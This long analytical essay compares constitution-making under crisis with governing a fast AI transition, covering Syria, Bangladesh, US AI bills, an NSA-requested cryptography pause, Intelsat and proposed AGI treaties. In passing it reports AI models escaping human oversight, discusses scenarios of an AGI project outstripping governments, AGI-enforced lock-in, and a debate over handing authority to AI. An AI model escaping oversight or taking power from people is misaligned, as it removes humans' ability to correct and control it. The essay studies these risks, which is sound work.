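Syrians for Truth and Justice's *The Constitutional Declaration in Syria* (2025) disputes that the declaration is clearly temporary. The group considers its 53 articles a hybrid, too detailed for a short transition but adopted without the public debate that a permanent constitution needs, and warns that the system could last for years. Human Rights Watch's *Syria Constitutional Declaration Risks Endangering Rights* (2025) warns that the declaration could entrench the president's control. Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that it does contain commitments on paper, including a ban on discrimination by race, religion or gender.

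Syria calls its current period interim but has few of the safeguards that South Africa had. According to the same Verfassungsblog article, al-Sharaa signed the declaration without prior agreement on basic principles. No independent body has the task of checking the final constitution against such principles, and no rival party is powerful enough to insist on such a body.

The legislature took more than a year to form. Local electoral bodies chose two-thirds of the members, and the president appointed the rest. The state news agency announced on 2 July that it was complete (Alzuhairi, 2026, *Final Third of People's Assembly Sends a Message of Loyalty*). In late November, officials had still not announced a drafting committee or a timetable for the permanent constitution, according to the Kurdish news agency ANHA (*Syria's permanent constitution*, 2026). There is time to write one before the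 five years end in March 2030, but so far al-Sharaa loses nothing by waiting.

### Bangladesh's July Charter

Bangladesh kept its old constitution in force and negotiated a list of changes to it. After an uprising drove out Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024, an interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus brought the parties together to discuss reform. Most of them signed the July National Charter on 17 October 2025. Its more than 80 proposals included a ten-year limit on how long anyone can be prime minister and a new upper house. In November an official order called a referendum on the main constitutional changes, to be held on the same day as the next general election. If voters approved, the new members of parliament would also sit as a Constitution Reform Council, with 180 working days to complete the changes.

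This follows Arato's order of negotiations first and then an election. In February 2026 voters approved the package, which they could only accept or reject as a whole. But the Bangladesh Nationalist Party had formally dissented from some of the proposals, including the method for filling the upper house, and it won more than two-thirds of the seats. Under the old constitution, that is enough to pass or block any amendment alone. In South Africa, the ANC had been 15 seats short of a two-thirds majority.

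## What the argument predicts for a fast AI transition

Postponing a lasting choice makes sense if people will know more later and still be free to choose. In a fast AI transition, in which AI changes society within months or a few years, they might learn a great deal while losing some of that freedom. A few writers have therefore begun to think about advanced AI in constitutional terms.

### Where the comparison comes from

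*AI as a Constitutional Moment*, a 2025 sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the comparison most directly. It argues that AI will force people to renegotiate the fundamental structures of society. The title recalls Ackerman's constitutional moments, but the posts use the phrase loosely, to cover unwritten norms as well as laws, and change that takes decades. AI could bring about such a moment because it affects work, schooling, health care and war all at once, and can spread without every company having to build new factories. It could also weaken ordinary people's political power, because a government that depends on millions of soldiers, workers and officials has to keep them reasonably willing to cooperate, and AI may reduce that dependence.

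The argument then faces the same problem as Elster's: people ought to change basic rules slowly and carefully, but if AI changes everything around the rules, leaving them alone is also a radical change. It also includes something like Elster's second paradox, since people get used to harm that builds up slowly, whereas a sudden shock may push them to act. The aim of the sequence is to get through the period without a catastrophe or an irreversible choice and deliberate properly afterwards, rather than to write good permanent rules under such pressure.

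The Harvard political philosopher Danielle Allen had called for institutional change earlier. Allen (2023), in *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready*, wrote that Americans were "only just beginning the work of renovating our representative institutions". Allen (2024), in *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, warns of the loss of democratic control over key state functions and the concentration of power in a few hands, and argues that avoiding these dangers will take new ways of governing. Because that argument is about what institutions must do, it supports the need for new rules more than it supports a parallel with constitutions written in a crisis.

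The parallel is closer in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that the organisation describes as work in progress. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The argument runs as follows:

1. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions its systems obey, and the obvious choice is to give its own governing board the last word.
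2. AGI may speed up AI research so much that it soon leads to superintelligence, which is far more capable than any person.
3. The project could then outstrip every government, and its board would decide what happens next, including whether to hand power back.

The project would become a world government in practice, and its internal rules would become the constitution, although the people who wrote them may have thought they were organising a research programme. Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how concentrated it is. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government can watch it and take it over. But a takeover would produce a government project "set up in haste and without multilateral involvement", which sounds much like the foundings that worried Elster.

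### Five predictions

The predictions in the table are inferences from the work of Elster and the other scholars of constitution-making, who were not writing about AI. No prediction is stronger than the findings behind it.

| Prediction | Basis in constitution-making | Strength of that basis |
|---|---|---|
| No broad settlement before people feel a crisis | Canada's failures in calm conditions, and the many foundings after war or collapse | Moderate, since about half of new constitutions follow no recent crisis |
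| Fear or enthusiasm shapes the choices | France in 1789 and 1848, Norway in 1814 | Good cases, but modest effects in experiments |
| People who control computing power and AI models use them as leverage | Troops and crowds in 1789, the threats at Philadelphia | Good evidence that threats occur, weaker evidence that they decide votes |
| AI projects ignore their founders' mandates, and bodies that must approve the terms have little real choice | Philadelphia, Paris and the agenda-setter model | Fairly good, but only where the convener is weak or the fallback is bad |
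| Rules address the event that triggered them | Iraq's reaction to Saddam Hussein, West Germany's to Weimar | Cases only |

### Alarm in 2026, but no federal law

The United States has had plenty of alarm about AI since April 2026, when Anthropic, a leading developer, announced its Mythos model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) attributes a remarkable shift in the policy debate to the model's unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. The shift was clearest among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing such risks.

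Congress reacted quickly at first. On 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, the core of a much longer discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill came seven weeks after the draft, which is fast for Congress on any subject.

A "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" followed, in the words of ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies. In a letter of 16 September, they cited these incidents and several whistleblower accounts and asked the Senate for binding safety standards. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for any of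 the main Senate proposals, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

The executive moved faster, and on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the word "constitution" somewhat ironically, since the terms amounted to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

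*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills under consideration by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
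| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

None of these bills is law. Only the SAFE AI Act has backers from both parties, because the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act has not formally joined the revised version.

This fits the prediction that a broad settlement needs a crisis, but it is weak evidence, because most bills in Congress fail whatever their subject and a few months is a short time. The reasoning also risks being circular, since if alarm in 2026 produced no law, a defender of Elster can always answer that the crisis was not bad enough. Testing the prediction would require defining a crisis in advance, for example as an AI incident that kills people or shuts down a major public service. A comprehensive law passed in a year without such a crisis would then count against the prediction,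 while a disaster followed by years of deadlock would count against Elster's further idea that crises supply the will to act.

The European Union has already provided a partial counterexample. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and the Act became law in 2024 without an AI disaster prompting it. However, the original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, the technology that soon mattered most. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled to modify" the Act to deal with generative models. The Act also resembles product-safety law. It regulates people who build, sell or use AI systems, and hardly addresses who should control the most powerful ones. In September 2025, California also acted without a disaster when it required large developers to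 publish safety frameworks, but its law is even narrower.

### Panic and optimism in the same month

Lerner and Keltner's experiments linked fear to caution and anger to risk-taking, so the prediction about emotion is that the strictness of AI rules will depend too much on the mood of whoever is deciding. Whether the rules will be too strict or too loose remains open. In September 2026 senators were responding to what headlines called a panic, and two weeks later the White House and developers agreed to project optimism.

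Neither episode shows that passion distorted a decision. After AI models escaped human oversight, ARI's letter asked for independent testing, which a calm person might also request. The administration's change of position after Mythos doesn't show distortion either, because Mythos was new information. Stronger evidence would be officials switching between very different rules within a few months without having learned anything new.

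Wishful thinking may be easier to spot. Like the clause against a coup in the French constitution of 1848, a law that orders a company to switch off a dangerous AI system is worth little unless someone outside the company can check that it has obeyed, or can cut the power. Senator Kennedy's proposal for an AI kill switch will need to address this problem.

### Chips, models and the power to wait

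In 1789 the king could call on his regiments and the radicals on the people of Paris. In a fast AI transition, the comparable assets would be advanced chips, the data centres that run them, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy use it). Forethought suggests that countries shut out of a leading AGI project could demand access to the weights by threatening to go to war or to withhold essential parts for making chips. It also worries that frightened outsiders might steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or launch military strikes.

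Developers are more likely to rely on warnings in Elster's sense. A developer who says "If we slow down, a less careful rival will get there first" is predicting what somebody else will do, so listeners can't dismiss the warning by doubting the developer's resolve. The warning may also be true. A government may give way even if it thinks the warning is probably exaggerated, as an employer may when the union leader says he can't hold back his members.

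Writing the draft is another source of influence. In October *Politico* published a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Elster distrusted legislatures that write constitutions because they have a stake in the result, and a company drafting its own regulation has a more direct stake. But the draft has not dominated the debate so far. The two newest bills in December were the strongest yet.

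Even without making threats, developers have a bargaining advantage because delay hurts them less than it hurts campaigners for regulation. A company under no binding federal rule can keep working while Congress argues. The campaigners believe that the danger grows every month, so they are under more pressure to accept a weak compromise. The developers' advantage would shrink if state laws became a real burden, because the companies would then also want a federal law soon.

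### Whether an AI project would obey its founders

The American convention of 1787 ignored its instructions partly because the Congress that gave them was weak. In Forethought's scenario, the governments that set up an AGI project would have the most power over it at the start, when it needed their money, chips and electricity, and the least once it succeeded. They might instruct the project to share its benefits or return power to elected governments, but by the time those instructions mattered, the governments would no longer be able to enforce them.

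OpenAI's history shows on a small scale how legal authority can fail. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Within five days the company had agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were to leave the board.

At present, though, the American government is in a much better position than that board or Louis XVI. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Assemblies usually obey a convener who still has power, so the prediction that AI projects will ignore their mandates applies only if a project becomes more powerful than the governments behind it.

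Legislatures could lose their say much earlier. Suppose ministers tell a parliament that a hostile country will have superintelligence within a year unless members approve an emergency project on the ministers' terms. In the agenda-setter model, a worse fallback makes ratifiers accept terms they would otherwise refuse, and the ministers would also control most of the information about how bad the fallback is. A right to amend the proposal would protect members better than a right to reject it. American legislators have so far had neither right over the September accord or the administration's reviews of unreleased models, because the executive arranged them without a vote in Congress.

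### Rules for the last incident

Mythos made officials worry about cyberattacks, and the summer's incidents led ARI and its allies to demand that models be tested before companies use them, even internally. Horowitz found the same pattern among constitutional framers.

The SAFE AI Act fits the pattern less well. According to Hashim and colleagues, it is the first bill to deal directly with AI that improves itself, and it would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. Self-improving AI has not caused a disaster, so its drafters were responding to a forecast. This suggests that warnings, like past events, can influence legislators, but it is unclear whether they can influence enough of them to pass a law.

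Reacting to the last incident can also be reasonable, as when West Germany's framers correctly diagnosed what was wrong with Weimar's presidency. To make a comparable diagnosis after an AI incident, investigators would need access to the company's records, and a rushed rule may address the most visible symptom instead of the cause.

### The cryptography pause

The clearest recent example of a decision under pressure concerns encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that some of the cryptographic methods in use online are weaker than experts had thought. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the government, that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer standards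 designed to withstand quantum computers.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, asked the companies to pause this research. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused it. One of the sources says Anthropic has been waiting since October. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied. The joint statement describes restricted access to the findings and new safeguards to keep models from helping with attacks, but it doesn't mention a pause.

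*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how secrecy held for months and then broke down within days. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards, which independent cryptographers called impractical. On 2 December the NSA urged everyone to upgrade at once, but the government said in a second statement that day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Bitcoin plunged, and an American official said that nobody needed to hoard food.

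Some of this looks like fear spreading by rumour, but the original decision looks more prudent than panicked. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so anyone with a good enough model could find them. The deadline is therefore real, although nobody knows when it falls. The NSA also had reason to fear that China would steal the findings.

According to one of the Reuters sources, Anthropic has lost nearly two months of work to the pause, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working at full speed during the pause, a 60-day standstill would use up about two-thirds of that lead. The 90-day figure is for AI in general, so the gap in code-breaking could be wider or narrower.

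A pause is easy to reverse, but the NSA is considering rules that might last. They include security clearances for AI researchers who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what commercial users can do, and first access for the agency to any important finding. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. The companies' foreign experts might have to seek exemptions or leave the work to American colleagues. The government tried and failed to control encryption in the 1990s, and the security expert Christopher Soghoian expects these rules to fail too because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". But Altman said it is rightly up to the government to decide who sees such work and when.

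VandeHei calls the government's handling of the affair smart and proactive, and it may have been. But a small group of officials and executives made the decision in private, and the research affects everyone who uses the internet. If the emergency pause becomes a system of clearances, a choice made within a few weeks under pressure will still govern a whole field of mathematics after the pressure has gone.

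### Seven times the capability in ten months

AI also changes while people are deciding what to do about it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that their time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If this rate holds for *t* months, time horizons grow by a factor of

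2^(*t* / 3.6).

| Process | Duration | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from discussion draft to bill | 7 weeks | 1.4-fold |
| Median constitution-making process | 10 months | 7-fold |
| Mean constitution-making process | 16 months | 22-fold |
| Wait before most of the SAFE AI Act takes effect | 18 months | 32-fold |
| Time allowed for South Africa's final constitution | 24 months | 100-fold |

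Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, or a little over three working days. If they kept improving at the same rate for ten months, the time a median assembly takes, they would reach about 185 hours, or more than four and a half working weeks. The models would therefore be able to do much longer tasks when the assembly finished writing its rules than when it started.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since the rate could rise or fall. In March 2025 METR had estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months over the preceding six years. At that rate, they would grow about 2.7-fold in ten months and just under fivefold in sixteen. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, and a sevenfold increase in a model's time horizon does not mean that society changes seven times as much.

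The growth matters most for rules that refer to a fixed level of capability. Such a rule might cover one company's best model when drafting begins and dozens of cheap models by the time it takes effect. For this reason, Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, although the draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

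AI could also speed up drafting, for example by comparing every article of a draft with every other one, which nobody at Weimar seems to have done in time. But writing was seldom the slowest part of making a constitution. Better software would not have helped Iraq form a cabinet sooner or helped rival parties trust each other.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Companies, agencies, legislatures, courts and foreign governments each make some of the decisions about AI, and there is no constitutional assembly, single text or day of adoption. Elster's points about roll calls, committees and the pride of framers therefore have little relevance. His points about threats, delay and fallbacks are more relevant because they apply to almost any negotiation.

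Most of the governments involved are also still working, and a country with functioning courts and elections can reject a bad AI law and try again. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a hurried attempt was the better choice only when the fallback was worth less than about 52.7.

That example assumed that the fallback stays the same, but with AI it may not. Suppose a country's existing rules are worth 60 today but lose 2 points a month as AI outgrows them. At first, a calm attempt with little chance of success is better than a hurried one. In less than four months, the fallback drops below 52.7 and the hurried attempt becomes the better choice. But new rules would become outdated too. If they lost value just as fast, much of the benefit of hurrying would disappear, and the country would need rules it can easily amend.

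Political crises also usually end. After 1789 and 1848, the crowds went home, tempers cooled, and later generations could repair some of the damage. If AI keeps producing new shocks every few months, people may never get a calm period in which to deliberate. But they may also stop panicking after living through many shocks.

### If the transition is slow

Many informed people doubt that the transition will be fast. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of work was 2040. *AI as a Constitutional Moment* is by a writer who, in 2025, would have been extremely surprised to see AI match human experts at every intellectual task by 2030.

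In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because companies and public bodies take decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. They distinguish what AI can do from how much people use it, so rapid progress in the laboratory doesn't refute their view. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, could concentrate power and leave society less resilient.

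If they are right, a country has time for a reform like Sweden's, with commissions, several elections and no emergency. The main danger would then be treating an ordinary technology as an emergency and adopting lasting rules out of fear, the mistake Elster's first paradox describes.

The cryptography episode supports both sides. Replacing encryption is the kind of slow work that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish it in their own systems several years from now, and even with great effort they expect it to take until the first half of 2027. But the discovery mattered without first spreading through the economy. A few researchers with unreleased models made the upgrade urgent for everyone, so even in a slow transition people could have only weeks of warning before some decisions.

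## Proposals for deciding about AI in advance or provisionally

People who expect only weeks of warning before a decision can prepare drafts and procedures and agree on triggers in advance. They can also settle only what is urgent and leave the rest open. Framers of constitutions have tried both approaches, with mixed results, and some writers now recommend them for AI.

### Problems that can't wait for better AI

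In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI that can do research will produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. People would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession about new weapons, AI-assisted seizures of power, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can be left to superintelligent AI, provided that it does what people want. For example, there is little point in spending more now on searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. But they give several reasons why other problems can't wait. The constitutional parallels in the table are not theirs.

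| Why waiting fails | Example from AI | Parallel in constitution-making |
|---|---|---|
| The problem arrives before the AI that could solve it | Someone uses moderately advanced AI to take over a country | Syria's president had full powers before anyone agreed on principles |
| Early rules become precedents | Rules on autonomous weapons and outer space | The one-vote-per-colony rule of 1774 |
| People and institutions change slowly | Treaties, terms of office, training for officials | Iraq's parties took three months to form a cabinet |
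| A fair deal is possible only while nobody knows who will win | The United States and China promise to share the benefits | Hungary's Communists wanted a strong court in case they lost the election |

The deal between the United States and China depends on power being worth less the more of it a country already has. Suppose that a country values its share of power at the square root of that share, and that two rivals agree that the winner of the race will give the loser 20 percent. A country with a chance *p* of winning can then expect

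with the deal: *p*√80 + (1 − *p*)√20 ≈ 4.47 + 4.47*p*

without it: *p*√100 = 10*p*.

If each country has an even chance of winning, a deal to share is worth 6.7 to each and racing without one is worth 5, so both should sign. But a country that puts its chance of winning above about 81 percent does better without the deal, so the opportunity to agree on one can disappear long before the race ends. The winner will also be tempted to break its promise, because keeping everything is worth 10 and sharing is worth only 8.9. Hungary's Communists got a court that could strike down the winners' laws, but the United States and China have no such court to hold the winner to the deal.

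### Drafts and triggers

If the will to act appears suddenly, as Elster's second paradox suggests, it is useful to have a draft ready before anyone wants it. De Gaulle's 1946 plan, for example, proved useful in 1958. But a finished draft also favours whoever prepared it, as Sunni negotiators found in Iraq. Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's recommendations avoid this problem because they improve decisions without settling in advance what will be decided. They want governments to remove barriers that keep civil servants in sensitive jobs from using the best AI models, and to start training those civil servants now. They also want developers to work out in advance how an AI system that must obey both the US Constitution and the president should act when the two may conflict.

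The proposed trigger is meant for a danger that grows in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify action. People would agree in advance on a point that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as when AI automates half the work of machine-learning researchers. That point is hard to measure. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). But writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so reasonable people could disagree about whether AI has passed the halfway mark.

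A trigger could also start a procedure. The United States might promise to pause the most advanced AI development for a month once a panel of experts finds that AI has reached the agreed point. It would use the month to negotiate treaties with other countries that pause too. However, prepared procedures have often failed when people most needed them. The French assembly broke its three-day rule a week after adopting it, and Iraq's leaders let the last day for a lawful extension pass. The companies that would have to pause might also have the most to lose from pausing, so somebody else must be able to make them do it.

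Independent evaluators working inside an AI company could tell whether it had reached an agreed trigger, although they couldn't order it to stop. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to leading AI companies, including offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this.

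### The long reflection and viatopia

The most ambitious proposal for leaving choices open is the long reflection, promoted by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection*, humanity would first reduce existential risk, the danger of extinction or of permanently losing its potential, to an acceptable level. It would then put off irreversible projects on a cosmic scale until it had worked out what is worth pursuing. Suggested lengths for this period range from centuries to millions of years.

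Another version of the same entry reports Stocker's objection that making humanity that safe would almost certainly require irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions people were supposed to postpone. A partial answer is to make such decisions hard but not impossible to reverse, as most constitutions do.

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* that ordinary social change is often irreversible too, so preventing it for centuries would take an extremely intrusive world government. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* considers how people might carry out the plan badly, whatever its proponents intended.

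MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one form of a broader idea he calls viatopia. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes this as a stage at which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. A teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education keeps options open. Similarly, people who disagree about the ideal society might agree on wanting wealth, a low risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. MacAskill contrasts this with designing a utopia, which has a bad record, and with solving one urgent problem at a time, which doesn't show which to prioritize when many arrive together.

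The formal definition is stricter. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome is worth 100, a society qualifies if it has a 60 percent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 percent chance of one worth nothing, since its expected value is 0.6 × 90 = 54. But people with different values will score the same futures differently, so they may not agree on whether a society is a viatopia. The informal list is more useful for negotiators, though someone would still have to decide whether a particular law keeps enough options open.

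Viatopia avoids part of Hanson's objection because it doesn't have to last long. MacAskill thinks superintelligent AI could reason quickly enough that the reflection might take little calendar time. He also recognises that if people postpone a choice without some idea of where they are heading, they may end up with whatever markets and rivalry between states produce.

### How Intelsat replaced its interim rules

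Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, is a more modest example of leaving choices open, and it succeeded. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests it as a model for an international AGI project but takes no position on whether such a project is desirable.

In 1962 the US Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries. The United States was well ahead in this technology and wanted a quick victory in the space race. European governments thought about threatening to build a rival system but realised that they couldn't. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements with these main terms:

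- COMSAT managed the system.
- Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 percent at first and never less than 50.5 percent.
- Important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points on top of the American vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so some Europeans had to agree.
- For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them for good.
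- The United States had to call a conference later to negotiate definitive agreements.

Everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted weak terms because they could bargain again later from a stronger position. The Americans got control of the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

Negotiations on the definitive agreements began in February 1969, and a committee worked to reduce the number of competing proposals. In early 1970 Japan and Australia offered a compromise, which a working group turned into a draft. The final conference agreed on the text in May 1971, and the agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, took management away from COMSAT after a transition, and included a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim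 rules had not allowed. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental organisation until its privatisation in 2001.

The interim rules lasted eight and a half years, so the Americans got much of the delay they wanted, but they did give up their majority. This was probably partly because they needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. They also wanted to win over developing countries, which would have been harder if the system had looked like something the Americans had imposed. In Iraq, by contrast, the promise to revise the constitution gave Sunni Arabs talks but no new bargaining power.

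### Whether the leader in AI would give up control

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model into a draft treaty. MacAskill wrote the draft partly in case some event suddenly makes politicians want one, and he expects many of the details to be wrong. The treaty is an interim arrangement, to be followed by a definitive one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

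The nine founding members would be the United States and eight other rich democracies that either share intelligence with it or are essential to the chip supply chain. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Major decisions would need two-thirds, which the United States could just reach with the 15 percent held by the other eight founders together. MacAskill calls this membership unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

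The United States expected to lose ground when it led Intelsat, but it may expect to gain ground in AI. Forethought acknowledges that this would make it less willing to trade later influence for early control. The five-year limit could also be far too long. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, five years would bring roughly fifty years of new technology, and by then the United States might not need its partners' chips or consent.

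The draft tries to prevent a takeover by physical means. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are stronger than a promise, but they work only as long as the United States can't copy the weights or build enough data centres of its own. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Ball quotes James Madison, who asked whether "parchment barriers" are enough against "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison thought they were not, and wanted each branch of government to have the means to resist the others.

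Defenders of an interim treaty can reply that having no treaty may be worse, because the leading country or company would have no duty to negotiate again and other countries would have no control over the switches. An earlier review, while the other members still had something to withhold, would strengthen the treaty, but it is hard to schedule because nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

### Constitutions that AI could enforce

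Even a fair settlement could last too long. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could make institutions far more durable than any in history. They call a feature of society locked in once there is much less uncertainty than before about how it will turn out in the long run. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarises how a dominant power could lock in a constitution:

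1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It makes police and military robots obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goal.

Forethought compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means. (The two men might not have settled much. By 1791 they disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank.)

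Constitutions have a median lifespan of 19 years, which implies a replacement risk of about 3.6 percent a year if the risk is constant. Cutting that risk to a tenth would raise the median lifespan to about 190 years, and cutting it to 0.1 percent a year would raise it to almost 700. A mistake like the combination of Articles 25 and 48 in the Weimar constitution would then last as long as the rest of the text, because the AGI would enforce those articles just as faithfully.

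Nearly every regime has eventually fallen. Forethought attributes this to limits on past rulers, who died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and faced rebellions and foreign rivals. It argues that advanced AI might remove most of these limits. The argument depends on AI that reliably keeps the goal people give it, and on someone powerful enough to impose that goal everywhere.

An AGI that can enforce a constitution indefinitely could also enforce an expiry date, or hold the winner of an AI race to its promise to share. Forethought thinks some treaties of this kind would benefit both sides, though they need not last forever. So an interim agreement should have a fixed end date before anyone gives an AI system the power to enforce it.

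### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about whether to hand authority to superintelligent AI, another choice that could be hard to undo. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this, and in many cases should. They argue that once AI is clearly better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, keeping people in charge leads to avoidable deaths. Supporters compare the handover to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once the cars are safer.

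Mills also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. But Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they make them less well. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed to Amodei's many public remarks supporting human control and said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Critics fear that handing some decisions to AI would lead step by step to giving up all control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

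Amodei answered Axios the same day. He called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will absurd, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes AI that governs society, but distinguished it from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Even for tasks, he thought it might sometimes make sense to slow or stop, for example to limit job losses or to keep AI from building its successors without enough supervision. In Mills's second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

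Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. All these companies sell AI that automates work, and Anthropic had gone public the week before. Commercial interest may therefore have influenced what each side said, though that doesn't make either argument wrong.

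Amodei, Wang and Altman all say they reject handing society over to AI. It is harder to draw the line between automating tasks and handing over government. Approving a loan, allocating a hospital bed and deciding which neighbourhood to patrol are all tasks, but a country that automates thousands of them has changed how it is governed. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could voluntarily and gradually hand over influence until they have lost much of their control. Competition could push them to continue even if it makes them worse off. Postponing the choice may therefore lead to a handover that nobody voted for.

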